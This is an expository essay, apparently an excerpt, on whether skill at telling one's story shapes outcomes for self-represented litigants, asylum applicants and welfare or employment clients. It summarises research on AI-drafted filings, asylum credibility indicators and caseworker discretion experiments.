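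A polished legal filing can also fail to tell the litigant's story well. Federal complaints have to set out facts that make the claim plausible, and case citations can't replace them. Cohen-Sasson suspects that chatbots are better at producing fluent, citation-heavy prose than at building an account from the litigant's own circumstances. Miss Harrell, who sued over her leaking engine in small claims court, never explained what the garage owner had promised. A chatbot that didn't ask her about this would have written a more impressive complaint that still left it out.

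AI drafts can also contain faults that the litigant's own version wouldn't have had. A database described by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, most of them in cases where people represented themselves. A judge who finds one invented case may well stop trusting the rest of the document. Lay users may not be able to spot such faults, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports finding no research on whether they can assess the quality of AI legal writing.

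The court data are some evidence against a large style effect, since win rates have not obviously risen even though the prose is much smoother. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of missing facts, because nobody has measured whether the AI-drafted complaints contain more of the facts that matter. Better wording could also have helped modestly, with weaker cases and fake citations offsetting the benefit.

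### When good prose costs nothing

Even if AI helps the first people who use it, the benefit may not last. Before chatbots, a careful letter took time and skill. People with hopeless claims were less likely to write one, so a reader could treat careful prose as weak evidence of a serious claim. Economists call this a costly signal, and it stops working when everybody can produce it with little effort.

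In a hypothetical group of 100 claimants, 50 have strong cases and 50 have weak ones. Without AI, 40 of the strong claimants write well, but only 20 of the weak ones do. A well-written letter therefore has a 67% chance of coming from someone with a strong case, compared with 25% for a badly written one. If 90 of the claimants, a representative mix of strong and weak, have a chatbot polish their letters, the chance for a well-written letter falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for claimants overall.

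The best measured example comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on the jobs site Freelancer.com. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their letters to the job before chatbots, but not afterwards. They then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In that market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before chatbots, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

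Those last two figures come from a model and may not carry over to courts. On Freelancer.com, the effort a worker put into a letter was a useful sign of the worker's ability. In a dispute over a deposit, fluent writing mostly shows that the tenant had a good education. If judges could never learn much from the prose about who was in the right, they lose little when AI makes everyone's writing fluent, and better-educated litigants lose an unfair advantage. But Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, worries that easily produced legal text could widen access to the courts while worsening the justice they deliver. This could happen, for example, if judges have to read many more polished complaints with fewer clues about which ones deserve their time.

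People who don't use AI could be worse off in either case. In the invented example, ten claimants write their own letters, and four of those letters are bad. One of those four claimants has a strong case, so a bad letter still implies a 25% chance of a strong case. Bad writing does as much harm as before and is now rare enough to stand out, although good writing no longer signals a strong case. The reader would be wrong to judge bad letters this way if the people who avoid chatbots are mainly elderly or have limited English, because their spelling would then reveal even less about their cases.

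People who write well without AI may be suspected of using it. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) reports that US prosecutors have started to use detector results against opposing lawyers. A lawyer can presumably defend herself against a false accusation, but a tenant who wrote his own complaint in his second language would find it much harder to prove that he didn't use AI.

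## Do asylum decisions follow the quality of the applicant's story?

Asylum decisions depend heavily on whether an official believes the applicant's story, and skilled storytellers can more easily show some of the qualities officials use to judge credibility. Nobody knows how many genuine refugees are refused asylum because they tell their stories badly, since researchers can rarely find out which accounts were true.

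Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone with a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. People who flee persecution rarely have documents that prove it, so an official interviews them, usually through an interpreter, and decides whether to believe them. Rejected applicants can normally appeal, and the appeal body may reassess their story.

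### How much depends on being believed

In Denmark, every claim that the Immigration Service rejects goes automatically to the Refugee Appeals Board. For *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) had refugee-law experts read 273 of the board's published decisions and record whether the board had believed the applicant. Two cases went back for reconsideration, and the rest were decided as follows.

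| | Appeal succeeded | Appeal failed |
|---|---|---|
| Board believed the applicant | 58 | 27 |
| Board disbelieved the applicant | 0 | 132 |
| No finding on credibility | 14 | 40 |

German administrative courts show a similar pattern. Legal researchers coded 236 of the courts' refugee decisions from the first three months of 2017. The courts disbelieved 105 applicants and refused all of them. They believed 114 but refused 65 of those on other grounds.

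Applicants who are disbelieved almost always lose, and those who are believed often lose too. But disbelief doesn't always cause the refusal. In 97 of the German cases, the applicant hadn't relied on any of the grounds in the Convention and could have lost for that reason alone. The courts disbelieved 44 of these applicants anyway, perhaps to support a result they had already reached.

### What German judges look for

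The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, advises officials to ask whether an account is detailed, plausible, and consistent with itself and with other evidence. Decision-makers call these credibility indicators. German courts justify them with the psychologist Udo Undeutsch's idea that accounts of real events differ in content from invented ones, because a liar has to build the story from general knowledge. The courts also ask whether the applicant raised each part of the claim promptly, and some consider how the applicant behaved or whether he seems an honest person.

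| What the judges relied on | For the applicant | Against the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| General plausibility | 16 | 62 |
| Internal consistency | 10 | 51 |
| Level of detail | about 15 | 47 |
| Timing of the claim | 4 | 43 |
| General knowledge | 6 | 10 |
| Demeanour | 13 | 11 |
| Personal honesty | 6 | 10 |

Judges cite the indicators mostly as reasons for disbelief. This is partly because judges who accept a story often don't explain why. In 52 cases they simply took the account as true and refused the claim on other grounds. The sample is also heavily skewed, since German courts publish only a small share of their decisions, and 132 of the 236 in the sample came from Bavaria.

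The most worrying figure is how rarely judges mentioned innocent explanations for an honest applicant seeming vague or inconsistent, such as an interpreter's mistake, a cultural difference, psychological strain or a lack of eloquence. Judges accepted one as a partial excuse in 7 cases and rejected one in 18, together about a tenth of all cases. Some of the rejections may well have been right, but these applicants depend on interpreters and many are traumatised, so innocent explanations surely deserved consideration more often.

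### Do honest people tell the same story twice?

When an applicant's second account differs from the first, officials often conclude that he made the story up. *Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015) cites research in which staff of the Swedish Migration Board said that looking for contradictions between accounts was their most common rule of thumb. The rule assumes that someone who lived through an event will describe it much the same way each time.

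Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002), in *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, tested this assumption on 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia. Britain had admitted them under group programmes, so none had needed a persuasive personal story to stay, and they had no obvious reason to lie. The researchers asked each person 15 set questions about a traumatic event and similar questions about an ordinary one. They asked the same questions again three to 32 weeks later.

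All 39 people changed some details of their accounts between interviews. On average, the number of discrepancies equalled 32% of the number of details in the first interview. One man first said of the military police that "we were slapped around" and later that "we were badly beaten". People changed details they considered peripheral more often than those they considered central, which is a problem for officials who treat small details as the best test of a real memory.

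Among people with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress, those who had waited longer between interviews had more discrepancies (a correlation of 0.70). People with milder symptoms showed no such pattern. If this holds generally, delays in the asylum system make the most traumatised applicants look less honest. But Herlihy and colleagues hadn't predicted the effect, and warn that it could be due to chance. The Bosnians had waited 159 days on average and the Kosovans 29, so some other difference between the groups could be involved.

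The 32% figure includes new information, which an official might not regard as a contradiction. More importantly, the study included no liars. It shows that honest people often change their stories, but liars might change theirs even more, in which case inconsistency would still be some evidence of lying. But a liar who has memorised a script might change it very little.

Dates cause particular trouble. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* draws on sworn statements by clinicians who had examined applicants. One described a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who compressed several years of separate traumatic events into a few months. Her written asylum statement had spread them over years, so an official comparing the two accounts would have found a serious contradiction.

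Interpreting can also produce contradictions. If an applicant describes attackers with "long sticks" in the first interview and "long knives" in court, he may have changed his story, or one of the interpreters may have chosen the wrong word. The interpreter is usually the only person in the room who speaks both languages, so nobody else can catch the mistake.

### How much detail is enough?

Officials have better reason to rely on detail, which modestly helps separate true statements from false ones. But it is hard to decide how much detail to expect. Heikola (2026), in *What is the required level of detailedness in asylum narratives*, points out that officials have no clear line between a sufficiently detailed account and a vague one.

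Some honest people also can't produce much detail. Herlihy and Turner cite a study of asylum seekers in which those with post-traumatic stress and depression had more "overgeneral" memories, meaning they recalled what used to happen rather than particular occasions. When asked about an arrest, such a person might say that soldiers often came at night. Culture also matters, because some people are used to describing their own feelings and others to describing dealings between families. *Culture and credibility* (2023) notes that researchers have hardly explored how culture affects the way applicants give statements and officials assess them.

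One sensible check is to compare how an applicant describes the alleged persecution with how he describes other parts of his life. An Afghan man told a German court that the Taliban had attacked him, but he couldn't explain why he had stopped for them, and when asked for more detail he said only that he "had been hit". The court considered whether he was simply a poor talker, but he had described his job at a bank and his trips to the market so vividly that his own lawyer had to stop him. The court concluded that he hadn't experienced the attack.

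This is much fairer than comparing him with an ideal witness, because it allows for how well he tells stories in general. It is still an imperfect test, because the man went to the market twice a week, and anyone can describe a routine more fluently than a single event. Also, if trauma makes memories of an attack less specific, a truthful victim would show the same contrast.

### Unlikely events and late disclosures

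German judges used plausibility more than any other indicator, and it is probably the one that depends most on the judge's imagination. In June 1942, four prisoners escaped from Auschwitz after stealing uniforms, weapons and a car. An official who heard that story from an applicant with no documents might well reject it.

Storytelling skill also matters in a less obvious way, because it helps applicants anticipate which details judges will want. In one case, an applicant said that he had broken free of a guard, leaving his clothes in the guard's hand, got past five more and jumped a two-metre wall. The judges disbelieved him, and complained that he hadn't described the layout of the house or where the soldiers were standing. If his story was true, he may have lost because he left out a few sentences describing the scene, which is a clear example of the missing-fact effect.

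The timing of a claim raises a similar problem. When applicants first mention an act of persecution in court, German judges treat the delay as a sign of exaggeration unless the applicant can explain it. They accepted the explanation in only 4 of the 47 cases where timing came up. In one of these, a Kurdish man hadn't previously mentioned his work in a regional parliament. He told the court that he and the first interpreter had trouble communicating, and that the interpreter had asked him to keep his answers short.

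Some of the most serious facts in an asylum claim are the most likely to emerge late. Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin (2007), in *Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews*, found that people who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty disclosing personal information to British officials than people who had suffered other violence. They also scored higher on shame and were more likely to dissociate, or lose touch with their surroundings, during the interview. A rule that penalises late disclosure will therefore tend to hurt survivors of sexual violence more than most other applicants.

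### When the interviewer doesn't ask

Applicants' stories sometimes lack detail because nobody asked for any. Bodström (2020), in *Asylum Decisions as Performances*, compared 44 asylum refusals with the interview records. The Finnish Immigration Service issued the refusals to applicants from Iraq and Afghanistan between March 2016 and March 2017. In 20 of them, officials called the account general, superficial or something similar. They often added that it lacked a sense of personal experience, which they took as a sign that the applicant hadn't lived through the events.

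Faisal (all names are pseudonyms) said that he received a threatening letter from a militia. The interviewer asked what the letter said and whether there was anything special about it. Faisal answered that it was handwritten and had a logo, a signature and a stamp. The interviewer moved on without asking what the logo looked like. The Service then refused the claim, partly because his account of the threats was "superficial". Finnish law obliges the Service to investigate the facts, so the interviewer was at least partly responsible for the missing detail.

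Abdul's interviewer, by contrast, did press him. Abdul said a secret relationship had put his life in danger, and the interviewer asked three times how it had begun. He mentioned a coffee shop, a trip to buy books, a petrol station and a restaurant, but kept adding new meetings instead of describing the first one. Later, when asked how the relationship ended, he gave a spontaneous and detailed account. The Service ignored this and rejected the whole relationship as too vaguely told. Abdul apparently had plenty to say, but didn't understand which part the interviewer cared about.

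Much of the harm to Haydar's case seems to have come from a single word. He told the interviewer that he was a "poet" for a political movement, meaning that he wrote the slogans for its demonstrations. One of his slogans had enraged an armed mob, and militiamen had already kidnapped another of the group's poets. The interviewer didn't ask what a poet did, and the Service decided that Haydar was "a normal ordinary member" whom the militias would have no particular reason to pursue.

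Officials can also spoil a story that the applicant told well. Mustafa explained that he left his home town because of trouble over his religion, and that strangers then tracked him to a second town. He said he fled again, and that kidnappers caught him when he ran out of money and went home. The official's written summary left out the second flight and the reason for his return. Without these facts, the kidnapping looked like an ordinary crime for ransom, and the Service dismissed the religious motive as Mustafa's "personal assumption". The official wrote this summary without AI, but an AI summary of an interview could drop the same connecting facts.

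Bodström collected the documents from applicants, most of whom thought the Service had got their cases wrong, so the sample can't show how common such failures are. The documents also date from an exceptional period. Finland had received about ten times its usual number of applications in 2015, and its asylum unit grew from 73 to 570 staff, so most of the interviewers were new.

Comparing written decisions with interview records is still valuable because it shows what the decisions leave out. A reader who saw only the decision refusing Faisal asylum would assume that he had been asked for details and couldn't give them. Smith-Khan, who studies asylum decisions in Australia, argues more generally that several people produce an applicant's testimony together, under the institution's control, but the institution treats it as the applicant's own work.

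### Looking like a victim

Psychologists have largely given up on demeanour as a way of detecting lies. In experiments, lay people who rely on it do about as well as chance. Even so, judges in 15 German courts relied on it in 24 of the 236 cases. One court showed an applicant photographs, supposedly of his dead relatives, and held it against him that neither his gestures nor his face showed appropriate emotion.

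Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014), in *The importance of looking credible*, ran what amounts to a matched-guise test of demeanour, in which an actor performed the same asylum interview in four ways. One version was neutral. The second showed signs of trauma, such as jumping at a loud noise and staring into space. The third showed behaviour associated with lying, such as long pauses and a stiff body. The fourth combined the signs of trauma and lying. Each of 118 students watched one version and rated its credibility from 1 (most credible) to 10 (least).

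| Version | Average rating (lower is more credible) |
|---|---|
| Signs of trauma | 4.51 |
| Signs of lying | 5.52 |
| Neutral | 5.56 |
| Signs of trauma and lying | 6.38 |

Rogers and colleagues expected the signs of trauma to make the man less believable, because many of them resemble what people take for signs of lying. Instead, the students believed the traumatised version most and the mixed version least. The difference between these two versions was the only one that remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Students interpreted the same behaviour differently depending on the rest of the performance, mostly reading hesitation as distress in the trauma version and as invention in the mixed one.

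The students seemed to judge the man by whether his emotions fitted what they expected of a torture victim. That puts people whom trauma has left numb at a disadvantage, and a real applicant may show signs of both trauma and nervousness. *Perceived credibility of asylum claimants*, a more recent experiment by Bailey, Given-Wilson and Memon (2025), found much the same. Its 128 participants gave higher ratings to an asylum seeker described as having post-traumatic stress when he showed fear or distress. Participants who felt anger, sadness or compassion also believed him more, while those who felt nothing believed him less. Their feelings may have influenced their judgment, but people may also feel more for someone they already believe.

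None of these participants was an asylum official, and experience may matter. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which a witness's display of emotion didn't affect how credible court judges found the witness, although it does affect lay people's judgments.

A polished performance may even make an applicant less credible. *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments of Sexual Orientation* (Ekelund, Skrifvars and colleagues, 2026) found that applicants who seemed more competent were believed less, perhaps because people suspected that a capable applicant was also capable of deceiving them. The researchers didn't deliberately vary competence, so this is only a correlation. But it fits a common complaint about the indicators, that officials want consistency and detail but may take too much of either as a sign of rehearsal. Applicants may do best if they tell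 a full, orderly story without seeming practised at it.

### Who decides, and who helps

The outcome can depend heavily on which official hears the case. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In Canada, an adjudicator named McBean rejected all 174 claims he decided in three years, 116 of them because he didn't believe the applicant.

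Differences in storytelling skill can't explain gaps that large unless the court sent nearly all the good storytellers to one judge. But such gaps do limit how much good storytelling can achieve. McBean seems to have found no account good enough, while the lenient judge in Miami accepted most of them. Storytelling skill presumably matters most with adjudicators between these extremes. We can't tell from grant rates whether strict judges demand better stories or are more suspicious of everybody.

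The standard can also change over time. Finland gave protection to 71% of Iraqi applicants in the year before March 2016 and to 21% in the year after. Applicants' stories can't have become that much worse in a year. Finland had removed one category of protection and revised its view of how dangerous Iraq was, but Finnish researchers whom Bodström cites argue that these changes don't fully explain the drop in the approval rate. They suspect that officials also began to demand more from each account, especially more detail.

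*Refugee Roulette* also reported that applicants in immigration court won 46% of their cases with a lawyer and 16% without one. Among 149 Canadian claims based on sexual orientation, 29% succeeded with a lawyer and 2.3% without one. The Canadian gap is slightly smaller in percentage points but much larger as a ratio, although the 2.3% is only about two successful applicants.

Lawyers choose their clients, as they do in the civil courts, and they also gather documents, find reports on the applicant's country and identify the right legal ground. We therefore can't tell from these gaps how much a well-told story helps by itself. In the German sample, 97 applicants asked for refugee status without relying on any ground in the Convention. A lawyer would probably have told them that they needed one.

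Lawyers also work on the story. Eastwood (2026) observed American asylum lawyers turning their clients into logical, coherent and trustworthy protagonists, so that judges would see them as people who wouldn't lie. This is good evidence that lawyers, who have a lot of experience, think the telling matters, but it doesn't show how many cases the reshaping wins. Having a lawyer isn't always enough. Faisal's lawyer asked him some extra questions at the interview, but none that drew out the missing detail.

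### Is there anything better?

Officials have to assess credibility because some accounts are false and applicants have a great deal to gain from a successful claim. If officials believed everyone, false claims would receive the same protection as true ones, and the system could well lose public support. Sweeney (2009) argues in *Credibility, proof and refugee law* that the assessment is legitimate and need not be harsh, since a statement can be credible enough to count as evidence long before anyone has proved it.

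Credibility assessment also helps many applicants. German courts must treat a believable account as sufficient even without supporting evidence, because refugees often have none. An authority that ignored stories and demanded documents would treat good and bad storytellers alike, but it would turn away most people who had fled in a hurry. Some attempts at a more objective test have been far worse. Czech authorities used to show men pornography and measure the blood flow to their genitals to test whether they were gay. The EU's highest court has since ruled that such tests violate human dignity.

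These are good reasons to keep assessing stories, but they don't justify every indicator. In some controlled experiments, assessments based on the content of a statement were wrong about 30% of the time. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants are truthful, and an official misjudges 30% of both the truthful applicants and the liars. The official will disbelieve 21 truthful applicants and 21 liars, so half of those disbelieved will have told the truth. The real error rate could be lower, because the people in these experiments worked from transcripts and couldn't ask questions. It could also be higher, because the official may be dealing with an interpreter, a foreign culture and a traumatised witness.

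Some psychologists advise using content analysis in asylum cases only to support a claim, never to undermine it. Taken literally, this can't be quite right, because if a feature is more common in true accounts than in false ones, its absence is at least slight evidence that an account is false. But its absence can be much weaker evidence than its presence. Suppose that 40% of honest applicants spontaneously correct themselves, but only 10% of liars do. A correction then multiplies the odds that the applicant is honest by four, while the lack of one reduces them by only a third. An official who gives the absence of such a feature as much weight as its presence is making a mistake, and the German figures suggest that officials more often cite what is missing.

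Critics of current practice mostly want officials to keep judging applicants' stories, but with better evidence about how people behave. Skrifvars, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological assumptions underlying credibility assessments in Finnish asylum determinations*, analysed decision letters from 56 Finnish cases, mostly refusals, and found that officials relied on beliefs about behaviour that research doesn't support. Officials already receive expert reports on conditions in each country, and *Psychological research evidence in refugee status determination* proposes giving them psychological evidence in the same way. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Governing Framework* adds that officials shouldn't disbelieve an applicant merely for reacting in a way that many people in the relevant studies did.

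That test seems hard to dispute, but it would remove only some of the errors. An official applying it would know that a person may honestly forget a date, but not whether this applicant did. Decision-makers also disagree about what they are measuring, which is a more basic obstacle. In *Credibility as a fuzzy concept in refugee law*, Jarlner, Hertz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 117 journal articles and found a deep split between those that treat credibility as a feature of the testimony and those that treat it as a trait of the person. They conclude that some indicators still in use are scientifically and legally flawed, and doubt that national asylum systems can produce fair and coherent outcomes.

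Officials could also be more reliable about giving applicants a chance to explain gaps and contradictions, as EU law already requires. An official who did this would have asked Faisal about the logo and Haydar about the poetry. These questions would help honest applicants more than dishonest ones, since an honest applicant usually has an answer, though a quick-witted liar would sometimes invent one.

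### Measured and inferred

Researchers have measured the connection between whether applicants are believed and whether they get asylum. They have also shown that honest refugees change their stories, and that students can find the same words more or less credible depending on how an actor delivers them. But no experiment described here gave working asylum officials a good and a bad telling of the same facts, so the claim that storytelling skill changes real decisions is an inference, though a strong one.

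The inference is strongest for missing facts. Officials write in their refusals that an account lacked detail, and Bodström's records show applicants who had more to tell. Some of them could probably have won with a fuller account, but some of those claims would have failed for other reasons. Even if the Service had believed everything Abdul said about his relationship, it might still have held that the Convention doesn't cover persecution by a vengeful family.

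The effect of style is much less certain, and officials' written reasons won't show whether it exists. Sean Rehaag and Hilary Evans Cameron gave 284 Canadian law students the file of a fictional applicant who claimed to be gay. When the file included a photograph that fitted a Western stereotype of a gay person, 88% of the students believed the claim, compared with 75.5% when the photograph didn't fit. Only one student mentioned the applicant's appearance as a reason. If an applicant's grammar or fluency influences officials in a similar way, they probably won't mention it either, and they may not be aware of it.

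## Do caseworkers favour the people who present themselves well?

Caseworkers seem to favour people who present themselves well, but the advantage looks small in experiments, and in one large study officers gave more time to jobseekers with a timid, passive manner. Asylum officials mainly decide whether to believe a story, while caseworkers in welfare and employment offices also decide how much effort to spend on people whose stories nobody doubts.

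### Too many clients, too little time

The standard account of this problem is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which describes teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal with people directly and have wide discretion over what each person gets. They are supposed to respond to individual needs, but they have far too many clients to do so. In Lipsky's view, at best they find reasonably fair ways of processing people in bulk, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Their choices add up to the policy that the public experiences. A city may promise everyone equal help, but clients don't get it if welfare workers give some of them an hour and others five minutes.

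Clients also need skill to judge how hard to push, because someone who waits her turn may never get attention for an unusual problem, while someone who demands her rights may antagonise the person she depends on. *The Effect of Clients’ Attributes on Street-level Bureaucratic Outcome* (Jensen, 2019) reviews older field studies of this. In an American welfare department in the 1970s, clients who treated help as a gift generally got more guidance than those who treated it as their due. Testy clients usually got little, although staff sometimes dealt with an unpleasant person faster to quieten him.

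When caseworkers have to choose whom to help, they often ask who deserves it. In *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?*, Jilke and Tummers distinguish three reasons a client may deserve help. She may badly need it, she may have worked hard to help herself, or she may be likely to succeed, so that the time won't be wasted.

Creaming means choosing clients because they seem likely to succeed. For example, an employment officer whose office is judged on how many people find work might choose to spend an hour on a recently qualified engineer rather than on someone who hasn't worked for ten years, even though the engineer might well have found a job anyway. In *Creaming among Caseworkers*, Guul, Pedersen and Petersen (2021) argue that creaming breaks the principle of equal treatment, except in rare cases such as medical triage.

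A good storyteller could gain an advantage on any of these grounds, because a caseworker often learns about a client's troubles, efforts and prospects from the client.

### Coming prepared and arguing the case

Döring argues in *The Public Encounter*, a 2019 doctoral thesis, that because caseworkers rarely know which clients will succeed, they rely on how well clients handle the appointment itself. Döring calls the relevant skill administrative literacy, the ability to obtain and understand what one needs from public offices in order to make sensible decisions. It includes narrative skill, but also reading and writing, knowing how offices work, and being able to press a claim.

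Döring asked 294 German public employees to imagine working in a job centre where a 35-year-old man with a retail background wanted funding to train as an accountant. In some versions he brought all the necessary documents and a correctly completed form, while in others some documents were missing and the form had gaps and errors. He also either answered questions easily and stressed that the course would improve his chances of a job, or struggled because he didn't understand several technical terms.

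Each participant read two of the four versions. After each one, they rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to spend extra time on the man, with a reminder that this could leave less time for others. Döring's estimates imply these averages:

| | Struggles with the questions | Answers easily and argues his case |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 5.67 | 6.28 |
| Prepared | 6.23 | 6.49 |

These differences are small. Preparation and communication together explained only about 1% of the variation in the ratings, and the effect of preparation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). But a later article, *Cream-skimming at the frontline* (Döring and Jilke, 2023), reaches the same conclusion from two experiments, so the result is less likely to be a fluke.

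The employees were slightly more willing to give extra time to the prepared man, who needed it less. The unprepared man had a form to correct and terms to learn, so an hour with a patient official would probably have helped him more.

This is only weak evidence of a style effect because the versions differ in more than wording. The fluent applicant makes a relevant point about his job prospects that the other man never makes. An official might also reasonably doubt that someone who stumbles over technical terms will finish an accountancy course. The incomplete form leaves out facts. Döring also recruited the participants from a consumer panel, and some may never deal with clients in their jobs.

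Guul and colleagues had a larger and more suitable sample of 1,595 Danish caseworkers. They varied whether a fictional client seemed competent and whether he seemed motivated. Caseworkers were most willing to make an extra effort for a client who seemed both, but motivation mattered more than competence. Gjersøe and Strand, in *The Street-Level Organisation in-between Employer Needs and Client Needs*, also describe Norway's employment service favouring more motivated clients, a practice known as creaming.

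This is partly good news for people who explain themselves badly, because a client can show motivation by turning up on time and applying for jobs, which doesn't take eloquence. But caseworkers can respond only to the motivation they see. A client who is depressed, or who speaks little because he is unsure of the language, may be just as determined but look indifferent.

### When need counts for more

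Creaming, or favouring the clients most likely to succeed, isn't universal. Jilke and Tummers showed 349 American teachers pairs of fictional students who were struggling with a question, and asked which one they would help if they had time for only one. The researchers varied each student's class rank, effort, race and gender independently to separate the effect of each.

Teachers chose students from the bottom 5% of the class 34 percentage points more often than students from the top 5%. They chose hard-working students only 6 points more often than "somewhat lazy" ones. Black students had a 12-point advantage over white students, and Hispanic students had a 9-point advantage. Gender made no clear difference.

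Lipsky expected teachers to prefer high achievers, whose success reflects well on them. The experiment strongly suggests the opposite, but it may make teachers look better than they are. Choosing the weakest student is easy in a survey, and the sample probably contains unusually committed teachers, since only 114 of the 7,500 invited by email responded and most of the other participants came through a newsletter.

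A teacher can see from a student's recorded low grades that the student needs help, but a welfare client whose problem is debt or a violent partner usually has to explain it.

### More time but no more training

Lundin and Häggblom (2022), in *Deservingness and street-level decision-making*, ran two large experiments with Swedish employment officers. These experiments come closer to testing how a client presents herself, because the client's manner was the sign of her need.

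In the experiment on working time, 1,965 officers divided their time between two fictional jobseekers, Anna and Boel. Anna's description was the same for every officer. Some officers read that Boel was "outgoing, confident and quite active", and others that she was "quiet, insecure and quite passive". Officers answered on a scale from 0 (much more time for Anna) to 10 (much more time for Boel). The average answer was 4.3 when Boel was described as confident and 5.5 when she was described as insecure.

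In the experiment on training, 2,262 officers decided whether to send a similar woman on an expensive vocational course with few places. Both experiments also varied why she was out of work. Either her employer had cut back or gone bankrupt, or she had resigned because she didn't like the job.

| What officers read about the jobseeker | Time | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, insecure and passive, as opposed to outgoing, confident and active | 1.2 points more on the 0–10 scale | No clear effect |
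| Resigned, as opposed to losing her job through no fault of her own | No clear effect | 60% of officers would grant a place, down from 75% |

So the same sign can matter a great deal for one decision and hardly at all for another. But the finding that manner had no effect on training is only moderately precise. The data are compatible with the insecure woman being anywhere from about 8 percentage points less likely to about 6 percentage points more likely to get a place.

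Lundin and Häggblom had expected signs of deservingness to matter most where officers have the most freedom. An officer can easily give someone another half hour, but training places come with rules, including that the course should have a good chance of leading to a job. The results for manner fit this expectation, but resignation mattered only for the decision about training. Lundin and Häggblom suggest that officers, who have to monitor jobseekers as well as help them, see a woman who walked out of her job as unreliable. She would then seem a poor choice for an expensive course but still need monitoring. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the data. Part of the 15-point gap may also reflect need, because the version in which the employer went bankrupt added that she had struggled to find work since.

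Time with an officer isn't purely a benefit, because officers also check up on people. But the insecure Boel got the most extra time from officers who considered helping clients the most important part of their job, so most of the extra time was probably meant kindly.

The Swedish result is hard to reconcile with Döring's. The German applicant who struggled was slightly less likely to get extra time, while the Swedish jobseeker who seemed insecure got considerably more. One possible reason is that Sweden tells its officers to give more support to people at risk of long-term unemployment, and a passive manner suggests that risk, whereas a badly completed form mostly suggests extra work. The Swedish study is probably the better guide to employment offices because it tested actual employment officers and had a much larger sample. If so, a polished manner may sometimes get a client less attention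 by making her look as if she can cope alone.

### Mentioning the strain

What a client mentions seems to matter too. In *Frontline employees' responses to citizens' communication of administrative burdens*, Halling and Petersen tested responses to requests like those Danish job centres receive. One person who was fired finds preparing a CV overwhelming and asks for more time. Another asks to leave a work placement at a restaurant where he feels bullied. A third wants fewer hours in a job that gives him palpitations.

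Halling and Petersen studied 1,048 caseworkers from 32 employment agencies and found that the caseworkers were more willing to help and to relax their demands when people described psychological strain. They also found some evidence that caseworkers responded more to members of the ethnic majority.

The caseworkers weren't wrong to respond, because discretion is meant to let them relax a demand that is making someone ill. But many people won't mention that a demand is making them ill, out of shame or because they don't realise that it counts. A man who asks to leave his placement without mentioning that he is being bullied there may look unwilling to work.

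The same could happen to a Swedish jobseeker who resigned because her manager harassed her. If she tells the officer only that she didn't like the job, she may lose her chance of a training place. The Swedish experiment didn't test this, but it would be a clear case of the missing-fact effect, and the officer could prevent it with one question.

### Caseworkers have to tell stories too

Clients often depend on somebody else's storytelling as well as their own. For *Which client is worthy of using discretion?* (2024), Berg, Oldenhof and colleagues observed 33 meetings in Rotterdam at which officials discussed 62 difficult cases without the clients present. Social workers from neighbourhood teams presented most of the cases. They wanted colleagues who controlled housing, benefits or shelter places to interpret a rule generously or make an exception.

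The social workers usually portrayed the client as a victim of circumstances or, less often, as a good citizen who needed a little help to become self-sufficient. Colleagues who resisted portrayed the client as not needy enough or as irresponsible.

In one case, a mother brought her son, a Dutch citizen, from Brazil to the Netherlands. Their stay with a friend went badly, and they ended up roaming the streets. The boy became malnourished and his teeth fell out. The municipal shelter refused them. After the social worker explained this, one official asked why the mother had come when the boy's father wanted nothing to do with him, and another asked whether she had considered going back. Neither disputed what had happened to the boy, but their questions suggested that the mother was partly to blame.

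Berg and colleagues conclude that the same client can become a victim or a culprit depending on how officials tell the story. Social workers knew this and adjusted their accounts, sometimes playing down or leaving out a criminal record. One complained that colleagues would make no exception for a young man leaving detention because he "does not have an attractive story".

A capable social worker can help a client who explains himself badly, because colleagues hear only the social worker's version. But this creates a new inequality between clients with persuasive social workers and clients with unpersuasive ones. The client also can't correct a mistake or answer an accusation, because he isn't invited to the discussion.

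Facts and scarcity mattered in the meetings as well as storytelling. Colleagues often agreed once they had a few more facts, such as whether the client had a passport or an address, or what else the team had tried. They argued hardest over resources in very short supply. One young mother was living with her child behind a curtain in the home of her former partner's mother. A shelter employee classed her as a "couch sleeper" and said that the shelter had to take the very worst cases. However moving her story was, giving her a place would have meant refusing one to somebody sleeping under a bridge.

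Berg and colleagues studied how officials argued, but didn't measure how often telling the story differently would have changed the result. The meetings were also part of an experiment that encouraged officials to bend rules, so stories may have mattered more there than in an ordinary office.

### What hypothetical clients can't show

In most of these experiments, staff said what they would do for an invented client, and people may be more generous in a survey than when they are busy at work. The invented cases also leave out most of what officials normally have to consider. Jensen included some of these considerations in a survey of 402 staff in Danish prisons, mobile police squads and drop-in centres. A client's demeanour and personal circumstances affected their decisions, but much less than the law did.

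A less obvious problem is that the researchers tell the client's story. The Swedish officers didn't have to notice that Boel was insecure, because they read it in the survey. A real Boel might sit quietly through a short appointment and leave the officer with no idea what she needed. Because these experiments always give the official the client's important facts in a clear paragraph, they may seriously underestimate how much a poor storyteller loses.

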